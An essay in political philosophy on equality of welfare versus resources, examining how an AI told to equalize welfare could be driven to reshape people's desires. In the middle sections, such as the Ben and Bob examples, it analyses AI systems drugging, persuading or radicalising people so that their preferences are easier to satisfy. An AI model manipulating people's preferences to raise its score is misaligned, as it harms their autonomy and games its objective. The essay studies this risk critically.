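# Expensive Tastes, Adaptive Preferences and the Engineering of Contentment by an AI That Equalizes Welfare

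## What it means to make people equally well off

Egalitarians in political philosophy hold that justice requires people to have equal amounts of something, but they disagree about what. Many people's first answer is that everyone should be equally well off. The first difficulty with this answer is deciding what "well off" means. If it means "satisfied", we can make a dissatisfied person better off either by giving her more or by changing her so that she wants less. Governments have mostly had to rely on giving people more, but a sufficiently capable AI might also be able to make them want less.

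In a thought experiment, a brother and sister, Felix and Nora, inherit some money and leave it to be managed by an AI whose only instruction is to make them equally well off. Nora is happy with a library card, a vegetable plot and plain food. Felix loves opera and old Burgundy and is miserable without them. If each gets half the income, Nora is satisfied and Felix is not. The AI could move money from Nora to Felix until they are equally satisfied. Or, if it has the means, it could use a drug or months of skilful persuasion to change Felix until he stops caring about Burgundy and looks forward to plain food. If "well off" means "satisfied", both options carry out the instruction, and changing Felix leaves more money in the account.

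A welfare-equalizing AI is a system whose goal is to make people's welfare as equal as possible. Felix and Nora already exist and have wants, so their case is different from one in which new beings are designed to be easy to please.

### Equality of what?

The economist Amartya Sen named the underlying question in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979), which asked in which respect egalitarians should want people to be equal. Bernard Williams's *Freer than others*, a review of a later book by Sen in the London Review of Books, explained that this question comes before whether to favour equality at all, because nearly everyone wants equality of something. Even libertarians believe in an equal right to exert oneself in the market and not to be taxed. Philosophers call the thing to be equalized the currency of equality, and three candidates have dominated the discussion.

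One answer is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, defined equality of welfare as the state in which no further transfer of resources would leave people more equal in welfare. He thought the idea had immediate appeal, although he went on to reject it. Money is worth having for what it does for people, so equalizing money without regard to how their lives go seems to mistake the means for the end. Equality of welfare also differs from the utilitarian goal of maximizing total welfare. Sen illustrated the difference with a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian would give the pleasure-wizard more money because he turns it into utility more efficiently, so the disabled man would have less income as well as getting less utility from any given income. A welfare egalitarian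 would give the disabled man more money.

The second candidate is resources, the goods and powers a person has at her disposal. A resource egalitarian gives everyone an equal share and leaves each person to make what she can of it, so Felix gets his half and must fit his tastes to it. John Rawls had proposed a version of this based on "primary goods", which he presumed every rational person wants, including rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Dworkin built a fuller theory of equal resources, starting from puzzles such as how a father should divide his estate among children with very different wants.

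Sen preferred a third currency, capability, which is a person's real freedom to do or be something. His examples in 1979 were basic, such as being able to move about, get enough to eat and take part in the life of the community. He objected that a list of goods leaves out what the goods do for people, and that utility measures only how people react to what they have. Martha Nussbaum later developed this objection in her own way.

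Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen took positions in between. Arneson proposed equality of opportunity for welfare, under which people bear the consequences of their own choices. Cohen proposed something wider, which he called "access to advantage", according to Robeyns (2015) in *On Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*. Advantage includes welfare but also other things, such as the use of one's legs.

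### How strong a claim is it?

An instruction to equalize something can be more or less absolute, which affects what counts as an objection to it. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) calls a claim about what people should be made equal in an "equalisandum claim". On a strong equalisandum claim, people should be as equal as possible in that respect, without qualification. On a weak one, they should be as equal as possible within the limits set by other values, but the claim does not specify those limits.

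Cohen then distinguished two kinds of objection. A nonegalitarian objection is that, even if welfare is the right thing to equalize, doing so without restraint would damage something else we care about. He imagined an official from the "Ministry of Equality" coming to the door to ask whether you are unusually happy today. The intrusion is a good reason not to enforce equal welfare exactly, but it doesn't show that welfare is the wrong thing to equalize. He gave the same answer to the worry that equal welfare would stop parents from favouring their children. An egalitarian objection is that equal welfare is the wrong kind of equality. Cohen's example is a man who needs a large income because he buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, and cannot be bothered to walk to the market. Cohen argued that if others have to pay for waste he could easily avoid, they bear an exploitative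 share of the burden, so the policy fails by the standard of equality itself. This kind of objection defeats both the weak claim and the strong one.

Taken literally, the siblings' instruction is a strong claim because it sets no limits. Most people would probably object first that the AI had no business drugging Felix. That objection is nonegalitarian, so a defender of equal welfare can accept it, add a rule against altering people without their consent, and still measure equality by welfare. That rule would not forbid the treatment if Felix agreed to it. A more serious objection is that the altered Felix, however cheerful and willing, still has not received what he was owed as a matter of equality. If that is right, no added rule will save equality of welfare, because satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure.

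### Three accounts of welfare

So far this report has used "welfare" loosely, to mean something like satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of welfare into the three standard kinds.

Hedonists hold that welfare is enjoyment, so a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Cohen widened this to include any agreeable or desirable state of consciousness. Desire theorists hold that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. On Cohen's definition, a person's preference is satisfied if the world is the way she prefers it to be, whether or not she knows it and whatever she feels about it. A father who wants his estranged daughter to be safe has that preference satisfied if she is safe, even if he never hears of it. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person for reasons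 other than her enjoying or wanting them. Critics call this view élitist, and some of its defenders respond with a hybrid view, on which these things benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

Defenders of all these theories can agree about an ordinary happy life, but they disagree about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experiences she likes while hiding from her that they are unreal. Suppose a woman whose great ambition is to write a fine novel spends the rest of her life on the machine, convinced that she has written one. A hedonist has to count her life a great success. A desire theorist does not, because the woman wanted to write a novel and has not written one. An objective list theorist who counts achievement and knowledge as goods will find very little of either in her life.

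Now suppose that, before the woman enters the machine, somebody alters her so that she wants only the experience of having written a novel. Her life on the machine is exactly the same as before. Yet a desire theorist who goes by present desires must now agree with the hedonist, since she has exactly what she wants. The list theorist's verdict does not change. More careful desire theories, which rank desires across a whole life or count only informed ones, might resist the hedonist's conclusion. None of this settles which account is true. The Stanford entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the experience machine, and a hedonist can reply that our dislike of the machine is a useful habit of mind but poor evidence about value.

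The choice of account also determines what the AI would have to do to Felix. If welfare is enjoyment, the AI only has to lift his mood, and he can go on wanting Burgundy as long as he no longer minds going without it. If welfare is preference satisfaction, a better mood leaves his preference unmet, so the AI has to change the preference itself. If welfare is a list of objective goods, neither treatment helps much unless contentment is on the list. Cohen confined "welfare" to enjoyment and preference satisfaction because most philosophers would regard objective accounts as alternatives to a welfare theory. The word has that sense below, except where the objective list is named.

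### Hard to please and easy to please

An expensive taste is a preference that makes a person need more resources than others to reach the same welfare. Philosophers often use luxuries such as Felix's Burgundy as examples. Sen wrote of people who must be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach the level others get from a sandwich and beer. But an expensive taste need not be for a luxury. Cohen pointed out that some people feel the cold badly and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as their neighbours. That is also an expensive taste in the technical sense, though nobody would call it self-indulgent. One of the main disputes between Cohen and Dworkin is how much it matters whether a person chose her taste.

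An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to a person's limited options, so that she wants only what she can get. The term comes from Jon Elster, whose model in *Sour grapes* (1982) was the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A more everyday case would be a clerk who is passed over for promotion year after year and comes to feel that she would never have liked the responsibility. Elster asked why anyone should judge a distribution by how well it satisfies people's wants when their lack of options shaped those wants. The fox thinks he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, but only because he was already convinced that he would not get them.

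Definitions differ on whether the adjustment must be unconscious. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adjust unconsciously to escape the discomfort of wanting what they cannot have. The broader definition also includes people who adjust knowingly, such as a runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and grows to love it. Calling a preference "adaptive" in this broader sense describes how it arose but does not by itself criticize it. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many of the preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

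Preference engineering means changing people's wants on purpose, here to make them cheaper to satisfy. Cohen remarked in passing that one way to get more preference satisfaction is "to cultivate, if you can, preferences that are easier to satisfy". People do this to themselves in small ways. A couple saving for a house might teach themselves to enjoy cooking at home as much as they used to enjoy restaurants. The AI in the thought experiment does the same to Felix, but to serve someone else's plan for dividing the money. Engineered contentment is the satisfaction the AI produces by changing what Felix wants or by acting directly on his mood, without improving his circumstances. Dworkin's definition of equal welfare covers only transfers of resources, and so in effect takes people's wants as given, whereas a welfare-equalizing AI could also change those wants.

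Equality of welfare gives too much to people with expensive tastes, because they are hard to please, and too little to people with adaptive preferences, because they are easy to please. Sen's lecture includes both problems. Besides discussing the champagne drinkers, it returns to the disabled man, now with a jolly disposition or low aspirations, so that he is no worse off than others in utility. Someone who equalizes total utility will do little for him, although he can move about no better than before. Cohen made the same point with Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled child in Dickens, arguing that egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first checking whether he was miserable.

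Preference engineering gets rid of an expensive taste by producing something very like an adaptive preference. After the AI changes Felix's tastes, Nora no longer has to pay for his Burgundy, so the complaint about expensive tastes no longer applies. But Felix now asks for little because an outside process has fitted his wants to a small share, which puts him close to the position of the fox. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster considered the limit of this process. If people's preferences could adapt without end, anything we did would satisfy them, and we could no longer use the aim of satisfying preferences to decide what to do. Human beings left to themselves are far from that limit, but an AI that could easily reshape desires would bring them much closer to it. An instruction to equalize satisfaction would then be very little help in deciding who should get what.

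Elster also thought the fox would have been better off with the grapes. It is less obvious that Felix would have been better off with the Burgundy, since many people doubt that he had a claim to it in the first place. Two questions remain. Should egalitarians want engineered contentment, and object only to the AI's methods, if at all? If they should not want it, would instructing the AI to equalize resources or capabilities instead of welfare rule it out?

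## How equalizing welfare can lead an AI to reshape desires

The AI that manages Felix and Nora's inheritance could change Felix's tastes instead of paying for his Burgundy, and the reason it would do so starts with Cohen's passing remark about cultivating preferences that are easier to satisfy. Cohen was thinking of a person who works on her own preferences, but his definition of preference satisfaction does not depend on who changes them. If Felix comes to want only plain food and gets it, his preference is satisfied, whether he trained himself or an AI changed him.

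No philosopher or computer scientist seems to have set out the rest of the argument in one place. The steps below are partly taken from the literature and partly reconstructed here.

1. A person's welfare depends on what she has and on how much she needs for each unit of welfare. Cohen describes people in this way when he discusses those who turn resources into welfare inefficiently and would need twice the ordinary share to be as well off as others.
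2. An AI can therefore close a gap in welfare either by moving resources or by reducing what the worse-off person needs. Cohen's remark implies this, although he made it about one person's satisfaction and not about equality between people.
3. The AI is able to reduce what people need, and can do so cheaply. This is an assumption about technology.
4. Among the ways of making people equal, the AI chooses one that costs less or leaves people better off. This is a reconstruction, since a bare instruction to equalize does not contain it.
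5. So whenever it costs less to change a person than to compensate her, the AI changes her. Computer scientists have argued for something close to this in the case of systems that serve a single person. Its application to equality between people is a reconstruction.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana needs 1 unit of resources for each unit of welfare, Ben needs 4, and the AI has 100 units of resources to divide between them. An even split would give Ana a welfare of 50 and Ben a welfare of 12.5. To make them equally well off, the AI has to give Ana 20 units and Ben 80, which gives each a welfare of 20.

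Now suppose the AI can use 10 units on persuasion or drugs so that Ben, like Ana, needs only 1 unit per point of welfare. Splitting the remaining 90 units equally gives each of them a welfare of 45. Ana gains as much as Ben, because she no longer has to support his tastes. Together they now need only 40 units to reach a welfare of 20 each, which used to take all 100, so the AI could use up to 60 units on changing Ben before either of them ended up below 20.

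If the AI can reduce what each person needs to 0.1 units of resources per unit of welfare, using 10 units per person to do so, the savings are larger still. Ana and Ben then need only 2 units each to have a welfare of 20. Including the 20 units used for treatment, this takes 24 units and frees 76. Most of that saving comes from Ben, whose share falls from 80 units to 2. But Ana's share also falls, from 20 units to 2, which more than covers the 10 units used to treat her, so treating her saves resources even though she was never hard to please.

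An official with the 76 units to spend might find equality of welfare more attractive than before. Cohen mentions the objections that helping people with very costly needs, such as kidney patients, could lower everybody else's welfare, and that a society which always put the relief of misery first would have nothing left for cathedrals. He counts both as nonegalitarian objections, which are reasons to limit equality of welfare but not to abandon it. Cheap preference engineering would largely remove them, because nobody's welfare would have to fall to pay for Ben and there would be money for a cathedral.

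### What the arithmetic takes for granted

To bring Ana and Ben to the same level of welfare, the AI must be able to compare how well off they are. This is a large assumption, but anyone who wants people to be equally well off has to make it.

The argument also compares Ben's welfare before the treatment with his welfare after it, which assumes that both can be measured on the same scale. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Russell (2019) distinguishes preference updates from preference changes. In an update, a person learns more about what she already prefers, as Ben would if he tried a cheap wine and found that he liked it just as much. A preference change does not come from such evidence, and Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. An update gives some reason to trust the later preferences over the earlier ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues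 that a genuine change of values gives no such reason, because the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. If that is right, Ben's welfare score of 45 after treatment is not a more accurate measurement of what was scored at 20 before it. A hedonist may be able to accept this, since enjoyment could be the same sort of thing before and after. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks that welfare is preference satisfaction, because the treatment has replaced the preferences used to measure Ben's welfare.

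The last assumption is that the AI cares about something besides equality. Suppose Ana and Ben have 50 units each, which give her a welfare of 50 and him a welfare of 12.5. Without using any units, the AI could make Ana harder to please, until she too needs 4 units for each unit of welfare. Both would then have a welfare of 12.5. Philosophers call this leveling down, which means making people equal by making the better-off worse off. Critics doubt that equality reached this way is an improvement in any respect, because it is good for nobody.

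An outcome of 12.5 each is as equal as 20 each or 45 each, because the gap is zero every time. A pure equalizer, meaning an AI that considers only the size of the gap, has no reason to choose one of these over another, or to avoid throwing all 100 units away. Telling it to equalize with as few units as possible wouldn't help, because it would then give nobody anything. Sometimes no transfer will close the gap. If Ana is cheerful with nothing and Ben is miserable with everything, even a pure equalizer has to change one of them, but it has no reason to prefer cheering Ben up to making Ana miserable.

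A sensible designer would notice this and add another instruction, perhaps to make welfare as high as possible once it is equal, or to bring everyone to a decent level without waste. Cohen's weak equalisandum claim, on which other values limit equality, allows both. But either instruction gives the AI a reason to change Ben's desires. An AI told to raise welfare or save money as well as equalize therefore has more reason to engineer contentment than one told only to equalize.

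### Scoring by preferences that can change

Russell gave the central warning without mentioning equality. He argued that an intelligent machine might deliberately modify human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His example was the software that chooses what people see on social media, which is designed to maximize the chance that a user clicks. It can do that by learning what she likes or by changing her so that her clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the software would get more clicks by making users more extreme. How far real systems have done this is an empirical question, but the argument requires only that a system can affect the preferences by which people judge its work.

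Russell also co-authored the paper that put this logic into mathematical form, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function is ordinarily fixed, but they let it vary with the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and whatever else affects how she evaluates things. Each action can now change both the world and the cognitive state, so the AI can affect how its later actions will be scored. They call this model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

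Once the standard can move, somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ for the AI's action, $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the reward function that goes with it. Over $H$ steps, scoring by her current preferences gives

$$U_{\text{current}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

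while scoring by her initial preferences gives

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The formulas differ only in a subscript, but they can lead to opposite choices. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories or want to see any. At each step the AI can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores the first exposure at -100, but once he is a believer he scores every further exposure at +100.

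Suppose that doing nothing scores zero, which fits the reported result. If an AI shows Bob conspiracy material at every step for H steps, its total score by his current preferences is $-100+100(H-1)$. That is -100 for one step, zero for two, 100 for three and 800 for ten. By Bob's initial preferences, the same ten steps score -1000, because each one counts as -100. An AI that scores by current preferences will therefore convert him whenever it plans over more than two steps, while one that scores by his initial preferences will leave him alone.

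Bob's initial preferences are only the ones he had when the scoring began, and they aren't necessarily his genuine ones. If he already believed conspiracy theories then, an AI that scores by initial preferences will keep showing them to him. If he later stopped believing them, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that the AI could bring about. They compare eight ways of scoring, including these two, and find fault with all of them.

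The example depends on its numbers, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It puts the believer's +100 and the unbeliever's -100 on one scale, so that one can offset the other. The case of Ben required the same comparison across a change of preferences. Someone who rejects this comparison can reject the AI's sum, but then needs another way to tell the AI what to do once Bob's preferences start to change.

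Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about long periods. Their model has finitely many states and no chance events, and a person in it has two possible reward functions. The AI can switch the person from the first to the second but not back. If the average score per step is higher after the switch than the best average available without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximizes the score by current preferences will make the switch. Any loss from switching occurs only once, so the gains that accumulate afterward eventually outweigh it.

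The theorem doesn't cover Ana and Ben's case, but similar reasoning applies. If the 100 units are a yearly income, lowering Ben's cost from 4 to 1 saves 60 units a year while keeping each person's welfare at 20. A treatment that cost 300 units would pay for itself in five years. An AI that plans for the rest of Ben's life could justify a very expensive effort to change him.

The AI's effect on Ben also looks very different under the two ways of scoring. In the table, "original" welfare is the welfare a person would have got from her new share at the cost she started with.

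| What the AI does | Ana's units | Ben's units | Ana's welfare, current / original | Ben's welfare, current / original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves resources only | 20 | 80 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Cuts Ben's cost to 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 / 45 | 45 / 11.25 |
| Cuts both costs to 0.1 and saves the rest | 2 | 2 | 20 / 2 | 20 / 0.5 |

Every row shows perfect equality when welfare is measured by current preferences, but only the first does when it is measured by original preferences. Before treatment, Ben could reasonably complain that the AI proposes to cut his welfare from 20 to 11.25 and count it as 45, though he may have no complaint afterwards. Russell raised a related puzzle about a woman called Harriet, who prefers A to B and could undergo an experience that would make her prefer B to A. She has no obvious reason to agree to it, since it would lead her to choose what she does not now want.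 Ben is in much the same position, unless he already wishes he had simpler tastes.

Whether lowering Ben's cost looks sinister depends on why it was high. Ben might be a wine snob, or he might be a kidney patient whose cost would fall if he got a transplant. Nobody would call the transplant preference engineering, although it could change the figures in the same way as changing his taste in wine. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. If the mathematics stays the same but the story about the two cognitive states changes, the AI's influence can seem desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not settle which outcome is best.

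Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. An instruction to equalize welfare makes no such distinction. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned what they like, they have changed by themselves, or it has taught them to behave in ways that improve its score. An inspector who saw only that Ana and Ben were equally satisfied could not tell whether the AI had satisfied Ben's existing desires or changed them.

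### From one person to many

Bob's AI looks after Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be adapted to a group by letting the changing reward function stand for the group's combined preferences. That isn't enough for equality, because a single combined score doesn't show who is doing well and who is doing badly. A welfare-equalizing AI needs a separate score for each person, each with its own changing standard, and a way to compare them. It might then aim to make the scores equal and, subject to that, as high as possible. This extension is a reconstruction, and it changes the AI's incentives in several ways.

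One change is that other people now supply most of the reason for altering somebody. If everyone is to have the same welfare $w$, a person with cost $c_i$ needs $wc_i$ units. With $M$ units to share among $n$ people, the highest equal level is

$$w=\frac{M}{c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_n}.$$

Suppose a village has 100 people and 200 units of resources. Ninety-nine villagers each need 1 unit of resources per unit of welfare, and the other, Ben, needs 101. The highest equal level of welfare is 1, which uses all 200 units, more than half of them on Ben. If the AI treats Ben so that he also needs only 1, everyone's welfare doubles, ignoring the resources the treatment uses. When an AI converts Bob, only his own later satisfaction counts in favour of doing it. In the village, the ninety-nine others also stand to gain, so they would have a motive to approve of the treatment even if they were uneasy about it,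 and Ben's objection would be outnumbered.

Equality also affects how many people the AI has reason to change. Suppose an AI instead maximizes the total of Ana's and Ben's welfare, and can use 10 units to reduce what either person needs per unit of welfare to 0.1. It does best by treating one person and giving that person all the remaining units, for a total welfare of 900. The untreated person would get nothing, but the AI would leave their desires alone. Treating both would leave 80 units, for a total of 800. (This result assumes a straight-line relation between resources and welfare. If each extra unit did less good than the last, the AI might treat and support both.) An equalizing AI has to bring everyone to the same level, so it has a reason to treat each person whose treatment saves more resources than it uses. The savings are greatest for people who need a lot of resources per unit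 of welfare, including lovers of Burgundy and Cohen's people who feel the cold badly.

The AI has an incentive to keep people who already want little from wanting more. Suppose Ana starts evening classes and comes home wanting to travel, so that her cost rises from 1 to 2. If the AI leaves Ben as he was, the highest equal welfare falls from 20 to about 16.7. By the AI's measure the classes have done harm, and it has a reason to steer her away from them. That reason is just as strong if Ana wanted little only because she grew up poor and never expected to travel. So besides turning expensive tastes into something like adaptive preferences, the AI has reason to protect the adaptive preferences people already have.

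As a possible safeguard, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, measured against how they would have developed under a baseline policy. If such a limit kept Ben's cost from falling below 3, and the change were free, he and Ana could each have a welfare of 25 instead of 45 or more. Ben would keep most of his old tastes. But the AI would still have a reason to push him, and everyone else in its care, as far as the limit allowed. Small changes in the same direction across a whole population could add up to a large change in what people expect from life.

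Russell urged "extreme caution" about intentional preference engineering on a global scale but did not rule it out. Later in the same book, he worried that people would come to depend on machines and lose their autonomy, and he called for a cultural movement to make people value autonomy and ability more. He accepted that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, and he thought superintelligent machines might have to help. His proposal would lead people to want to do more for themselves, whereas an AI that equalizes welfare has a reason to make them want less. If some large-scale changes of preference are acceptable, an objection to the AI's changes has to rest on what they lead people to want, how the AI brings them about, or whether people agree to them.

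Scoring everyone by the preferences they started with would remove the AI's reason to treat Ben, because 45 units would still give him a welfare score of only 11.25. But Ana would still get less because of his tastes. He would keep receiving 80 of every 100 units, and she would keep receiving 20 even after the evening classes had given her more ambitious wants. Dworkin, who was not writing about AI, objected in 1981 to giving people like Ana less so that people like Ben could have more. He therefore rejected welfare as the measure of equality.

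## The case for equal resources

In a 1982 essay, John Rawls imagined two people with the same income. One is content with milk, bread and beans, and the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A critic could object that comparing people by income treats these two as equally well off, though they are plainly not equally satisfied. Rawls answered that the unhappy one still has no claim to a larger income. Cohen thought the argument defeated equality of welfare but did not show that Rawls's primary goods were the right replacement.

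### Taking responsibility for what one wants

Rawls reasoned that people "have some part in forming and cultivating" what they want. Anyone who wants to compensate the wine lover must therefore argue that holding him responsible for his tastes is unreasonable, and Rawls thought this argument treats people as "passive carriers of desires". The person content with beans has presumably adjusted his tastes over the years to the income he could expect. It would be unfair to give him less now to spare the wine lover the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

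This view rests on a division of responsibility. Society owes everyone basic liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of other goods, and citizens have to fit their aims to the share they can expect. Wanting something more strongly does not entitle a person to more. Rawls compared this with religious toleration, under which the state gives no weight to how strongly one believer objects to another's faith. He assumed that people can revise their aims, and he set aside those with special medical needs, so his argument applies to Felix's Burgundy but not to a kidney patient's dialysis.

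The bean eater's inexpensive tastes, which Rawls approved of, look a lot like adaptive preferences. But Rawls wanted people to adapt to a fair share, and the clerk who stops wanting promotion after years of being passed over may have adapted to an unfair one. Rawls also expected people to adapt their own tastes. If an AI changes Felix's tastes for him, he comes much closer to being a passive carrier of desires than he was when he asked for Burgundy.

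Cohen found Rawls's view of tastes hard to reconcile with his view of effort. Rawls would not reward people for trying harder, because their willingness to try depends partly on abilities and opportunities they were lucky to have, and nobody can separate that part from the rest. The same seems true of tastes, so if people earn no reward for being partly responsible for their effort, why should they pay in full for their tastes? This is a good objection, and Dworkin tried to provide a safer defence of equal resources, one that does not depend on how far people choose their tastes.

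### Louis and Jude

In a 1981 article, Dworkin imagines a father dividing his estate among five children: one who is blind, a playboy, a would-be politician, a poet with humble needs and a sculptor who works in expensive materials. Dworkin thought most people would accept a larger share for the blind child but not for the playboy, with the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between. Equality of welfare is attractive because it explains the blind child's claim to a larger share, but it supports the playboy's claim in the same way.

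Dworkin then made the problem harder with Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Equality of welfare requires everyone else to pay for this taste. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000), a review of Dworkin's book *Sovereign Virtue*, describes the usual reaction, which is that an egalitarian would not condemn Louis for cultivating his tastes but would not ask anyone else to pay for them.

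Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, observed that choosing such a taste seems irrational, which raises the question of whether egalitarians need to worry about people like Louis. Under equality of welfare, though, Louis would lose very little. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units of resources and each needs 1 unit per unit of welfare, so everyone has 10 units and a welfare of 10. If Louis trains himself to need 3, the highest equal level of welfare falls to about 9.8. Everyone, including Louis, loses about a fiftieth of their welfare, but his share of resources rises from 10 units to more than 29. If he thinks a life with claret is better, whatever it does for his satisfaction, the change could be well worth it to him.

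Dworkin didn't think the obvious reason for refusing Louis, that he chose his taste, could be the real one, and he used a man called Jude to show why. Jude begins with very modest desires and needs fewer resources than other people to be as well off as they are. Then he reads Hemingway and cultivates a desire to watch bullfights. He now needs more than before, but still less than anyone else.

Suppose Jude and a neighbour share 120 units of resources. The neighbour needs 3 units for each unit of welfare, and Jude at first needs only 1. To make them equally well off, we give Jude 30 units and the neighbour 90, so each has a welfare of 30. Jude then reads Hemingway, wants to go to Spain, and now needs 2 units for each unit of welfare. If we hold him responsible for his choice and give him nothing more, his welfare falls to 15. He then has a third of his neighbour's resources and half of his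 neighbour's welfare, and the only reason to deny him more is that he acquired a new taste.

If choosing a more expensive life were enough to disqualify a claim, we would have to refuse Jude as firmly as Louis, which most people would not want to do. Dworkin's explanation is that Louis asks for more than a fair share of resources and Jude asks for less, so we must already have an idea of a fair share that does not come from measuring welfare. On his view, Jude is entitled to 60 units both before and after he reads Hemingway. Arneson and Cohen both tried to keep choice central to the theory, and Cohen thought Jude should have his trip but perhaps accept a somewhat smaller income than other people.

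The beginning of this story matters most for an AI that can reshape desires. Jude had 30 units while his neighbour had 90 because he liked cheap things, and under equality of welfare nobody had wronged him. Preference engineering can put anyone in that position. Felix after his treatment is very like Jude before he read Hemingway, and his contentment is the official reason for giving him little. Upbringing can have the same effect without any AI. Prospect's review of *Sovereign Virtue* recalls Sen's point that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do, so they need more resources to reach the same level of satisfaction.

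Dworkin also argued that satisfaction is the wrong thing to compare even when nobody's tastes are expensive. Hardly anyone pursues only enjoyment. Two scholars may both value creative work, but one would give up far more enjoyment for it than the other. Making them equal in enjoyment may make them unequal in something they care about more.

Dworkin had a separate argument about people's judgments of how their lives are going overall. Jack and Jill are equally healthy and successful at work, and they enjoy their days about as much as each other. Jack thinks any busy, ordinary life is full of value, while Jill, who has been reading Nietzsche, thinks most such lives are failures, including her own. Dworkin saw no reason to move money from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs. An AI could bring their ratings together by persuading Jill that ordinary lives have value. If Dworkin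 was right, this would not make the two more equal, because they were not unequal to begin with.

Dworkin compares people's lives by how much each person can reasonably regret. A person can reasonably regret being denied a fair share of the world's resources, but not lacking an unfairly large one. So we have to know what a fair share is before we can say how successful her life has been. It seems to follow that if a woman loses her fair share and an AI then stops her from minding, she still has reason to regret the loss, even though she no longer does.

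### The auction and the envy test

Dworkin's account of a fair share begins with people shipwrecked on an uninhabited island, where nobody owns anything. Each of them gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. Everything on the island is then put up for sale by an auctioneer, who adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids.

Suppose Felix and Nora are among the castaways, with 100 shells each. Many of the others like wine, so Felix's shells buy only a few bottles of salvaged Burgundy and a small hut. Few care for gardening, so Nora gets a large and fertile plot. Felix may be much less satisfied than Nora, but each bundle cost 100 shells, so either could have bought the other's and chose not to. The auction therefore passes the envy test, on which a division is equal if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. The test has nothing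 to do with the emotion of envy. Pomona College's course notes on Dworkin give a modern version, in which a tiny apartment in Manhattan is worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming because so many more people want to live in Manhattan.

The price of Felix's wine reflects how much other people wanted it. What he pays for his taste therefore depends on what they give up, not on how disappointed he is. Under equality of welfare, he would have received more shells to make up for his disappointment.

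Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, notes that Dworkin treated the envy test as necessary for equality but not sufficient. Dworkin imagined someone who trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gives everybody an identical crate. Nobody prefers another person's crate, so the division passes the test, but a castaway who hates eggs and claret could reasonably complain. An auction does better because the goods on sale depend on what all the bidders want.

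When people start to work and trade, the bundles we compare have to include their jobs. A woman who teaches for low pay has no complaint against a banker if she prefers her own work and pay, taken together, to his. If she would rather have his job and income but could never get them, the envy test fails and she may have a claim.

### Disability and unwanted cravings

An auction cannot distribute eyesight or a healthy spine, and luck would soon upset an equal start. Dworkin separated brute luck from the results of risks that people choose to take. If two people start with the same money and only one gambles and loses, the loser may envy the other's savings but has not been treated unequally. Insurance lets people turn some brute luck into a matter of choice. Someone who could have insured her house against earthquakes but spent the money on a holiday chose to gamble.

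Nobody can insure against a condition she was born with. Dworkin therefore asked what cover people would have bought, on average, if they had equal resources and knew how common and how serious a disability was, but not whether they would have it. Suppose that one person in a hundred is born blind, and that under these conditions people would pay an average of 50 units for a policy that pays out 5,000 if they are blind. The government then collects 50 units from everybody and gives 5,000 to each blind person. Dworkin proposed treating a lack of marketable talent similarly.

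Pomona College's notes raise two objections to the imaginary insurance scheme. Someone who never bought the policy never took a gamble, so it is hard to see how the scheme turns her bad luck into a choice. And the average policy might pay too little for her to live decently, in which case she would still envy other people. The scheme seems better at setting a level of support than at proving that the result is equal. But the payment depends on a person's condition, not her mood. If the policy covers wheelchairs, Cohen's cheerful Tiny Tim gets one, and an AI could not reduce his claim by making him even more cheerful.

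The same division between powers and tastes applies to the two versions of Ben. He has a claim to help as a kidney patient, since people would insure against kidney failure, but not as a wine snob.

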